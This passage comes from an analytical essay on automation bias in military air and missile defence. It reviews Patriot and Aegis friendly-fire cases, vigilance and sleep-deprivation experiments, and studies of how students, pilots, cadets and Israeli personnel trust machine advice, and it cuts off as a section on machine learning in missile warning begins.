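Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how an organisation can build automation bias into its rules. The two systems do similar work, and both can launch missiles without human approval. But the Army told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default and trained them to trust it. The Navy has several qualified officers and sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk of accidents.

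Their comparison appeared in November 2024 and used the Vincennes as the Navy's example. A month later the Gettysburg shot down an American fighter, so in the cases described here, Aegis and Patriot crews have each mistakenly shot down two aircraft. The Aegis shootdowns killed 290 people and the Patriot shootdowns killed three, but the difference is because one of the four aircraft was an airliner.

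Two accidents each are too few to show which approach is safer. Even if both systems had the same number of opportunities for an accident, either one's true accident rate could be up to about 14 times the other's, based on a standard 95% confidence interval. Their opportunities were not equal, since Patriot's accidents happened within two weeks, in some of the busiest airspace of the war, while the Navy's happened 36 years apart. The crews also faced different threats with different equipment, so nobody can isolate the effect of doctrine.

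The Navy's accidents show that a preference for human decisions is not enough to prevent mistaken shootings. The best evidence that the Army trusted Patriot too much comes from its guidance and training, and that evidence would be just as strong if neither aircraft had been shot down.

### What changed, and whether it lasted

The first response was to stop trusting Patriot almost entirely. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still controlled Patriot launches in 2017.

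The Army's later changes were more measured. It added oversight to the chain of people who decide whether to fire, upgraded the software and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors began teaching crews to query the system for evidence that would confirm or contradict its labels. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was to accept that Patriot could be wrong. In Britain, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and making the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure.

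When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Army still had not made training substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. Displays also changed slowly. Defense News' *Raytheon's new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less 'Pong'* (2018) describes the manufacturer's work on the first new look for the controls in decades, 13 years after the Defense Science Board had asked for changes.

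Realistic exercises need plenty of friendly aircraft. After the war, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, called for simulations that would load a Patriot battalion with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A crew that practises only against enemy missiles learns that firing is always right, which is dangerous when there are 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, as there were in 2003.

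It is unclear whether the retraining has lasted, as Hawley's assessment is now nearly ten years old. A friendly-fire incident in the 2026 war with Iran may not provide newer evidence, because it may not have involved a Patriot battery. On 2 March, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootings to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could include a Patriot battery. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) describes a television interview in which Iranian pilots said they suspected the same, although they were also claiming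 credit for causing the confusion. If a fighter was responsible, the incident reveals nothing about Patriot crews, American or Kuwaiti. Better evidence would come from unscripted exercises that measured how often crews reject false tracks and how often they reject real missiles.

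## Experiments on long watches, lost sleep and automated aids

The military cases cannot show how much fatigue matters, because nobody measured how tired the crews were or gave the same alarm to a rested crew. Researchers can do both in a laboratory. They have tested how well people watch for rare signals, how they perform after losing sleep and what they do when a usually reliable machine makes a mistake. Psychologists in Berlin also tested whether sleepy people trust a machine more than rested people do.

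### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. *Workload Transition*, a National Research Council book, reports that they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review.

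Mackworth imitated the task with his clock test. A pointer moved around a blank dial one small step per second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The watcher had to press a key after each double jump. Twelve double jumps came at irregular intervals in each half-hour of a two-hour watch. People missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

Most of this vigilance decrement had therefore appeared by the second half-hour. A 30-minute break after the first half-hour brought performance back to its starting level. In another version, a telephone call after an hour urging the watchers to try harder also improved their performance for a while. Cutting a watch from eight hours to four might help a crew sleep, but it would do little to reduce a decline that happens in the first hour. Changing places every half-hour would probably help more.

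*The vigilance decrement*, another 2025 review, reports that other laboratories found similar curves. Some researchers also timed responses and found that people who still noticed the signals reported them more slowly over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes.

A detection rate can fall even when people are paying just as much attention. *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 paper, argues that the rate also depends on response bias, which is how readily a person reports a signal when unsure. Signal detection theory separates bias from sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from everything else. It measures sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals the person reports, F is the share of non-signals the person reports by mistake, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

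Suppose an operator starts a watch by reporting 84% of faint launches and 2.3% of harmless flickers, which gives a d′ of 1 + 2 = 3. Later the operator reports only 69% of launches. If the operator now reports only 0.6% of flickers, d′ is still 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, so the operator can tell launches from flickers as well as before but has become more reluctant to report anything. If the operator still reports 2.3% of flickers, d′ has dropped to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which means the operator's sensitivity has fallen.

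A break may restore sensitivity, but an operator who is reluctant to report may need clearer instructions about when to do so. Some reluctance is reasonable in early warning because attacks are so rare. It reduces false alarms but makes a missed attack more likely.

Mackworth's figures may not apply to a modern warning centre. Laboratory signals are usually faint and brief, and Elliott, an early critic, noted that close simulations of radar and sonar searches never produced this kind of decline. Software now does most of the searching for launches, but operators still have to watch for its mistakes, which should be much rarer than Mackworth's 24 signals an hour.

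### Lost sleep

Julian Lim and David Dinges combined 70 studies of people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. The largest effect, 0.78 standard deviations, was on lapses in simple tests of attention, in which people respond to a signal as soon as it appears. The average sleep-deprived person did worse on this measure than about 78% of rested people. The effect on the accuracy of reasoning was only about 0.13 standard deviations, small enough that it could be due to chance. If judging an alarm resembles the reasoning in those tests, lost sleep is more likely to make an operator miss an alarm or respond late than misjudge it.

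In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported an experiment in which healthy adults spent two weeks on restricted sleep. Those limited to six hours a night or less ended up performing as badly as people who had missed one or two whole nights of sleep. But they rated themselves only slightly sleepy, so they would have been poor judges of whether they were fit to stand a watch.

Many sailors get less sleep than that. In a 2021 audit, GAO estimated that 14% of officers on the Navy's surface ships got enough sleep and that 67% slept five hours or less a day. The officers reported their own sleep, which people do not always estimate well, but the shortfall is too large for such errors to explain. Investigators had already named fatigue as a factor in the 2017 collisions of the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain, which killed 17 sailors.

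Little public data exists on missile-warning crews. They work at fixed sites and can go home after a shift, so they probably sleep more than sailors at sea, but they still work at hours when people normally sleep. The false alarms of 3 June 1980 and 26 September 1983 both came during night shifts, and people recognised both as false. However, two cases with no measurements of sleep are weak evidence of what happens on an average night.

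### When a reliable aid is wrong

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment on whether a computer aid meant to reduce human error causes new errors. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues had 80 students perform a simplified flying task, half with an aid and half without.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA that evidently covers the same experiment, describes the task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the correct button. There were 100 such events or prompts over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

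The aid announced events and gave students instructions. It failed to announce six real events, which tested for omission errors, and gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, which tested for commission errors. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
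|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce an event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid missed 3% of the events that the aid failed to announce, but students with it missed 41%. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

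The bottom row of the table shows that the aided group did better overall, although the published paper's abstract says that people without the aid "out-performed" those with it. The abstract's claim is true of the events on which the aid failed. The aid helped students get about 11 more ordinary events right and made them get about six others wrong. It would therefore do more harm than good if each error it caused were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as each error it prevented. In early warning the difference in harm could be enormous, since confirming a false attack is much worse than being slow to label a routine satellite launch.

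The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced about 81%, and they thought it gave wrong instructions more often than it did. Many followed it anyway, even though they could have looked at a gauge they knew was right. Asking operators how much they trust their software may therefore be a poor way to find out whether they check it. Commission errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map.

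Steering with the joystick took up much of the students' attention, so a less busy crew might check more. But a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, also found automation bias among people whose only task was reading medical scans or heart tracings. Operators at a warning centre may therefore not check the software's output even on a quiet shift.

In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in their errors. On average, participants followed just over three of six wrong instructions and missed nearly two of six unannounced events. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not help, but teaching people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. Military crews have much more practice working together than pairs of students, but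 a second operator adds no protection if both accept what the same screen shows.

### Pilots and the wrong engine

Professional pilots also follow wrong advice. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared two kinds of electronic checklist with a paper one in a simulated engine emergency. Jovchevski and colleagues report that an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Despite contrary cockpit readings, 75% of those using it shut the engine down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

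One of the two electronic checklists required a pilot to acknowledge each completed step, while the other sensed completed steps and marked them automatically. Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist can discourage pilots from gathering information if they rely on it to learn the state of the aircraft instead of looking at the instruments. They thought that performing the steps from memory could have a similar effect. The Army's rote drills for Patriot crews may have carried the same risk.

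The 75% and 25% figures may represent very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes an experiment with 12 airline crews and the same three types of checklist, probably in the same simulation. If four crews used each type, the percentages represent three crews and one crew. Even if the checklists had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance nearly half the time. The study therefore illustrates well how a checklist can mislead a crew, but gives a poor estimate of how often this happens.

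Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a later simulation that gives better evidence that pilots are vulnerable to automation bias. Before a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could help confirm an engine fire. An automated alerting system then falsely reported a fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other evidence, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

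These pilots knew the right rule and did not follow it, which is a serious problem for any military that tests what its crews know but not what they do during an alarm. Experience does not reliably help either. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in a 1998 study by Mosier and others, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

### Sleepy people and a wrong diagnosis

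If tired operators checked their software less than rested ones, night shifts would combine fatigue with overreliance on software. Earlier experiments gave some reason to expect this, because people who lost a night's sleep had gathered less information when supervising a machine. But tired people might also know they were likely to make mistakes and check more carefully to compensate. In 2011 Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, published an experiment that tested both possibilities.

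Thirty-two engineering students trained to supervise a simulated life-support system, which automatically controlled oxygen, pressure and other conditions in a cabin. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, an alarm came on. The student had to find the cause, choose a repair from a menu and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Students also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, about twice a minute.

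Half the students had an aid that diagnosed each fault and left the rest to them. The other half had an aid that also carried out the repair, once the student approved, and controlled the system in the meantime. Both groups could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers warned everyone that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and told them to check each diagnosis before starting a repair.

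Each student worked one daytime session and one from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., a week apart and in random order. On both days they got up at 8 a.m., so they had been awake for 20 hours when the night session began and for nearly 24 when it ended. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. Students had the aid only in the middle three blocks. Late in the second session, after 36 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. For half the students this happened during the day, and for the other half at night.

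| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (almost asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Average response in a simple reaction test | 293 milliseconds | 309 milliseconds |
| Time spent before ordering a repair, with the aid | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary data checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Sleepy students checked more of the data, and far fewer of them accepted the wrong diagnosis, so fatigue did not make over-reliance worse. They may have taken the extra three seconds because they were slower, but that would not explain why they opened more of the readings.

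The aids also worked as intended. Students correctly identified 92% to 96% of faults without help and more than 98% with it, and were about as accurate at night as during the day. With the more automated aid, they also dealt with faults just as quickly at night. Students whose aid gave only a diagnosis were slower in their first aided block at night, but caught up later. These results support Horowitz's view that software can make up for some human weaknesses.

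The sleepy students reported working harder to achieve this. At night they also took longer and longer to click on the icon as the session went on, even with an aid. They seem to have protected the main task by neglecting a less important one. When the more automated aid was unavailable in the final block, students who had been using it struggled much more at night than by day. A warning crew that depends on software could face a similar difficulty if the software failed at the end of a night shift.

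How thoroughly the students checked the aid explains much of the difference in errors. Among the 16 who received the wrong diagnosis by day, the nine who rejected it had examined all the data needed to test it. The seven who accepted it had examined only 62% on average, and their checking had declined over the session while the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. Manzey and a colleague had described this complacency a year earlier in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. But checking does not prevent every error. In related experiments by Manzey's group, some people looked at the contradictory information and discounted it, while others looked at it without taking it in.

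The experiment was small. If sleep made no difference, a gap at least as large as seven against one would appear about 4% of the time. If two more of the sleepy students had accepted the diagnosis, that figure would have been about 25%. The evidence on checking is firmer because it compares all 32 students with themselves. No replication appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. For now, the results give good reason to doubt that one night without sleep makes people trust an aid much more, but weaker reason to believe that it makes them safer.

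The daytime result is as important as the one at night, because nearly half of the rested students accepted a wrong diagnosis minutes after examining correct ones, despite an explicit warning. This fits the earlier worked example, in which a rested operator who skipped checks let through more false alarms than a tired operator who did the checks.

### From a simulated cabin to a warning centre

The Berlin task resembles missile warning in some ways. Software interprets an alarm, a person decides whether to accept its interpretation, and other work competes for that person's attention. The person can also look at the data behind the software's conclusion, as officers did in November 1979.

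However, the students dealt with nine faults an hour, while a warning operator may go years without seeing the software report an attack. If checking declines during a few hours of correct diagnoses, it could decline much further over years of them. But an attack warning is so unusual that even a complacent operator might double-check it. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

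Every alarm in the Berlin experiment signaled a real fault, so the students had to decide which fault had occurred but never whether there was one. A warning crew's most important decision is whether an attack is happening. A tired person might be good at diagnosing a known fault but too ready to believe a false alarm or dismiss a real one. The students could also try again after ordering the wrong repair, whereas a crew that confirms a false attack may not be able to correct the report before other people act on it.

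The Berlin students had missed only one night's sleep. They knew they were sleepy, which may be why they took more care. The people in Van Dongen's experiment felt only slightly sleepy after two weeks of short nights, so they might not have compensated in the same way. Many naval officers are in a situation more like theirs than the students'. An experiment that restricted people's sleep for two weeks before giving them a faulty aid would be a much better test of whether chronic fatigue makes automation bias worse.

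Careful checking also worked in Berlin because conclusive evidence was available within seconds. A missile-warning crew may have no radar data when it makes its first report, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence to check, however careful it was.

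## Experiments on how cadets, soldiers and the public use machine advice

The students in Berlin and Chicago had no military training, and the airline pilots were flying simulators, not judging attacks. More recent experiments have used military tasks, some with military participants. American cadets followed a machine's wrong advice less often than civilians of the same age, and Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike on advice from software than on advice from human intelligence officers. Both results suggest that soldiers may resist automation bias better than the older experiments imply. The size of the difference depends on what the researchers counted as trusting a machine too much or too little.

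### Identifying aircraft with a machine's help

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to learn how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. Their theory resembles Horowitz's three periods of trust but applies to individuals. It predicts that people who know nothing about AI will distrust it, those who know a little will trust it too much, and those who know a lot will trust it about the right amount. The middle group would be an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

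Each participant learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and some features were partly or completely hidden.

After giving an answer, the participant usually received advice from a supposed team member and could then keep or change the answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing them, and gave either right or wrong advice. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood. The conditions came up at random, so the advice was right only about half the time,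 even when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people changed their answers. They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, familiarity with the subject, and experience such as programming. After advice from the algorithm, people with the lowest background changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with more background, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Across levels of familiarity alone, the rate rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

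The fall in switching at high background scores is less certain than the rise at lower ones. In the regression behind these figures, a background score of *b* adds 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*² to the log-odds of switching. This peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them more background went with more switching. The 16% figure is for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where the equation gives about 19%. The best-informed participants therefore switched about as often as the least informed.

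It is also unclear how much of the switching was due to over-trust. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by deferring to a machine that has supposedly been tested extensively. Counting every switch also fails to separate switches that corrected a mistake from those that introduced one.

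Horowitz and Kahn also found better evidence that knowledge helps, among people who had done badly during practice. Of these people's switches that either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one, the share that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. The better-informed people were better at choosing when to take advice, which is closer to what a warning crew needs than switching less often.

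### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They emailed all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

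To measure automation bias, they looked only at the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of wrong-advice rounds | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

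The two pairs of figures for wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. About half the rounds had wrong advice, which would be 796 for the civilians and 258 for the cadets. The civilians followed it in 143 rounds, or 18%, and the cadets in 20, or 8%. The published 18.2% and 8.3% come from a regression that also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI, but the adjustment barely changes the percentages. The higher pair is the better guide to how often people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.

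The difference between the cadets and the civilians is unlikely to be due to chance, because their 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians) do not overlap. However, the cadets' figure comes from only 20 mistakes, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than the observed one.

The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians switched 11% to 12% of the time in both cases. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibration, because the cadets seemed to want a reason to trust the adviser. But the cadets were responding only to the description, since both advisers were wrong equally often. A crew that trusts software because its manufacturer calls it thoroughly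 tested could make the same mistake.

The paper's summary statistics show higher overall switching rates of 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their minds much less often than civilians.

### What counts as aversion

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was almost equally common in the two groups and far more common than automation bias. They conclude that the cadets' training and experience may protect them against wrong advice without making them more willing to take correct advice. That would be worrying for early warning, because a crew that rejected nearly half of its software's correct advice would lose much of the software's benefit. But most of that figure is probably due to how Kahn and colleagues counted aversion.

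The paper counts participants as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. Suppose a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly, the algorithm agrees, and the cadet keeps the answer. Because the cadet has not switched, this rule counts the round as a rejection of correct advice. The paper describes keeping only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, which would have excluded this one, but the totals suggest that such rounds stayed in.

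The reported totals of 1,592 rounds for civilians and 516 for cadets include all rounds with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted the participant. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 rounds. The same calculation for the cadets gives 524. Both results are close to the reported totals.

If Kahn and colleagues had counted only the rounds in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer, they would have had half as many, about 780 for the civilians and 262 for the cadets. Advice that is right half the time contradicts half of all first answers, regardless of a person's skill. For example, someone who is right 80% of the time will disagree with 80% of the wrong advice and 20% of the right advice, which averages 50%.

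In many of the 718 rounds where civilians were counted as rejecting right advice, they were probably right already and had nothing to change. Civilians received right advice in about 796 rounds. If all 718 were true rejections, they accepted only 10% of the right advice but 18% of the wrong advice, which would be very strange.

The true rate of rejection depends on how often people's first answers were wrong, which the published totals do not include. If people did as well in the easier rounds as they did during practice, civilians kept a wrong answer against right advice about 80% of the time and cadets about 51%. If both groups' first answers were instead right 65% of the time, the figures would be about 72% and 68%. So the two groups may have differed a lot or hardly at all. Even small departures from an equal split between right and wrong advice would also change these estimates. The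 researchers could easily settle the question from the original records, which include everyone's first answers.

The finding about automation bias holds up better under the same correction, which applies because wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. If people were right as often as during practice, wrong advice changed a right answer about 35% of the time for civilians and 10% for cadets. If both groups were right 65% of the time, the figures would be about 28% and 12%.

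Even a corrected count would not quite measure aversion, which means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgment. The algorithm was right about half the time, while the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. A cadet who ignored it completely would sometimes have rejected correct advice, but would have done better overall than one who always followed it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that people may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

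A better measure would use a machine that is more accurate than the operator. Suppose an operator working alone judges 77 of 100 tracks correctly and the software judges 90 correctly. If the operator gets only 82 right with the software's help, they have lost at least eight correct answers by overruling it. If they get 94 right, they are overruling it at the right times. Counting refusals alone would not distinguish these two cases.

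Researchers can also give people the same advice but vary its stated source. By that measure, the cadets showed almost no aversion to the algorithm, since they switched 6.5% of the time when the advice was attributed to it and 6.1% when it was attributed to a human analyst.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI helped the cadets, but write that they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) puts the claim more strongly. But nobody assigned some cadets to training and others to none, or tested the cadets before they came to West Point, so they may already have been better at the task when they arrived.

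The groups differed in several other ways. The cadets attended an American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country. The cadets who volunteered may have been unusually conscientious. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread and many people had seen one give a wrong answer that sounded confident. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. They are right about the identification task, but people's trust in an algorithm's advice could still have changed in three years.

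The biggest difference was in how well people could identify aircraft. The cadets got 77% right in practice and the matched civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. This matters because people who are good at a task should be slower to defer to a machine, even if they trust it equally. If a person is right with probability *p*, the machine is right with probability *m* and their errors are unrelated, the chance that the machine is right when they disagree is

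*m*(1 − *p*) / [*m*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *m*)].

Suppose civilians and cadets all think the machine is right 70% of the time. When the machine disagrees with them, the chance that it is right is 68% for a typical civilian, who has reason to switch, but only 41% for a typical cadet, who has reason to keep their own answer. The cadet would look much less prone to automation bias, although both have the same opinion of the machine.

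The gap between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. But there were only five practice rounds, so luck would account for more than half of the variation in those scores within each group. The adjustment therefore removes only part of the effect of skill, and it cannot show whether the civilians were bad at the task or were not trying.

Knowledge of AI is a less convincing explanation. The cadets had an average background score of 0.41, against 0.25 for the civilians, and Kahn and colleagues argue that this puts them further along the curve towards good calibration. Yet in Horowitz and Kahn's regression, switching was most common at a score of 0.42. The two papers weight the parts of the score differently, but with the older weights the cadets would still average about 0.39. Based on the earlier curve, they should therefore have switched slightly more than the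 civilians. In the new regression, background in AI also had no clear effect on who followed wrong advice.

The cadets' opinions of AI could have played a part. They were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians and also more worried about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while among civilians agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. However, opinions about AI did not predict errors in the regression either, and Skitka's students followed an aid they had underrated. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Because opinions may not predict behavior, such surveys are useful for learning what officers want from a system but cannot show what they would do during an alarm.

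If skill at the task explains most of the gap, a military might reduce automation bias more by teaching operators to read sensor data than by teaching them about AI. An operator who knows how sunlight reflected off clouds appears in infrared satellite data can reject a false launch warning without understanding how the software works.

The experiment also left out some of the conditions that make operators unreliable. It took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not measure the effects of a long watch, and it did not deprive the cadets of sleep. It also could not detect omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

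### Israeli personnel and proposed strikes

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a military AI system that recommends targets. They tested it in two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who had to decide whether to approve strikes.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no evidence of automation bias, which legal scholars often assume will lead people to approve whatever a machine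 recommends. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The Israeli participants preferred the human source, while the cadets had treated the algorithm and the analyst almost alike. The stakes may explain the difference, because the Israeli participants had to imagine killing people, while a cadet who misidentified an aircraft only got a survey answer wrong. Horowitz and Kahn describe earlier research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. But other explanations are possible, since the two groups also differed in nationality, experience and task, and many of the Israelis may have had strong views about the war in Gaza.

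A preference for human sources can be reasonable. If intelligence officers are right about 90% of targets and the software about 80%, someone who approves more of the officers' targets is well calibrated. If the software is right about 95%, the same behaviour is algorithm aversion. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which targets were genuine as well as how willing people were to approve a strike.

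For the same reason, the result does not rule out excessive trust in the software. If only half of the targets from each source were lawful, a participant who approved 70% of the officers' targets and 60% of the software's would be trusting both too much. The experiments are good evidence that these soldiers did not defer to the software simply because it was a machine, but weaker evidence that they checked its recommendations well enough.

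People may also behave differently in a war than in an experiment. According to early reports from Gaza, operators had only seconds to review targets suggested by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If so, a soldier who distrusts the software might still approve its targets because the rules allow it. The Army's training put Patriot crews in a similar position in 2003.

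Detailed information had a large effect. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features, which help people see the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. This is promising if people accept more good recommendations and fewer bad ones, but an explanation that makes all recommendations more persuasive could replace aversion with automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

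### From targeting to early warning

Soldiers' reluctance to approve a strike may not carry over to a warning crew. Someone who is unsure about a strike can often wait, and refusing protects the civilians near the target. A warning crew has no such safe choice, because rejecting a real attack or confirming a false one could do great harm.

The Israeli participants also had a different responsibility from a NORAD crew. They were deciding whether to approve an attack, whereas a NORAD crew reports how confident it is and leaves the decision to others. Crew members might check the software less carefully if they expect somebody above them to catch a mistake, or more carefully because a mistake could be so much worse than a bad strike. The targeting experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

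Doubting the software is also more reasonable in nuclear warning than on a ship under missile attack. Nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly all of the software's attack warnings would be false, so an operator would be right to suspect each new one. On the ship, most of the warnings could be true, and an operator who was just as suspicious could get the crew killed. If researchers measured only how often people reject a machine's advice, the two operators would look equally averse to it.

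The aircraft task probably understates automation bias in early warning, partly because participants had to give an answer before they saw the advice. Warning software usually labels a track before an operator has formed an opinion, so the label can anchor the operator's judgment. A military could likewise hide the label until the operator has recorded a judgment, but it would have to show that this did not take too much of the three minutes.

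The participants also had not seen a run of correct advice that could make them complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review, in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The Berlin students had such a run before the wrong diagnosis, and warning software may be right about ordinary launches for years. Targeting software can also produce far more recommendations than an experiment would. Shereshevsky gives the example of a system that generates 50 targets a day, where people might have found 100 in a year. A soldier who checks the first few carefully may be less careful by the fiftieth.

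Operators might also ignore the software. In research published by the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers recorded what participants did when they faced decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The researchers questioned the usual assumption that people always give an AI tool's advice some consideration. An operator who ignored the software would not follow its false alarms, but would also not benefit from it when it was right.

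More detailed information would help a warning crew only if it let the crew test the software's conclusion. A display that reads "94% likely to be a missile" gives an operator little to check. One that shows the heat signal over several seconds, the position of the sun and which satellites detected the object might let the operator recognise reflected sunlight, although it would not be an independent check.

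## Machine learning in missile warning since 2024

The United States is adding machine learning to the software its missile-warning crews use. One project would clear false tracks from operators' screens, and a newer one would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single picture. The few published accuracy figures come from a development trial, not from crews at work.

### Clearing the screen

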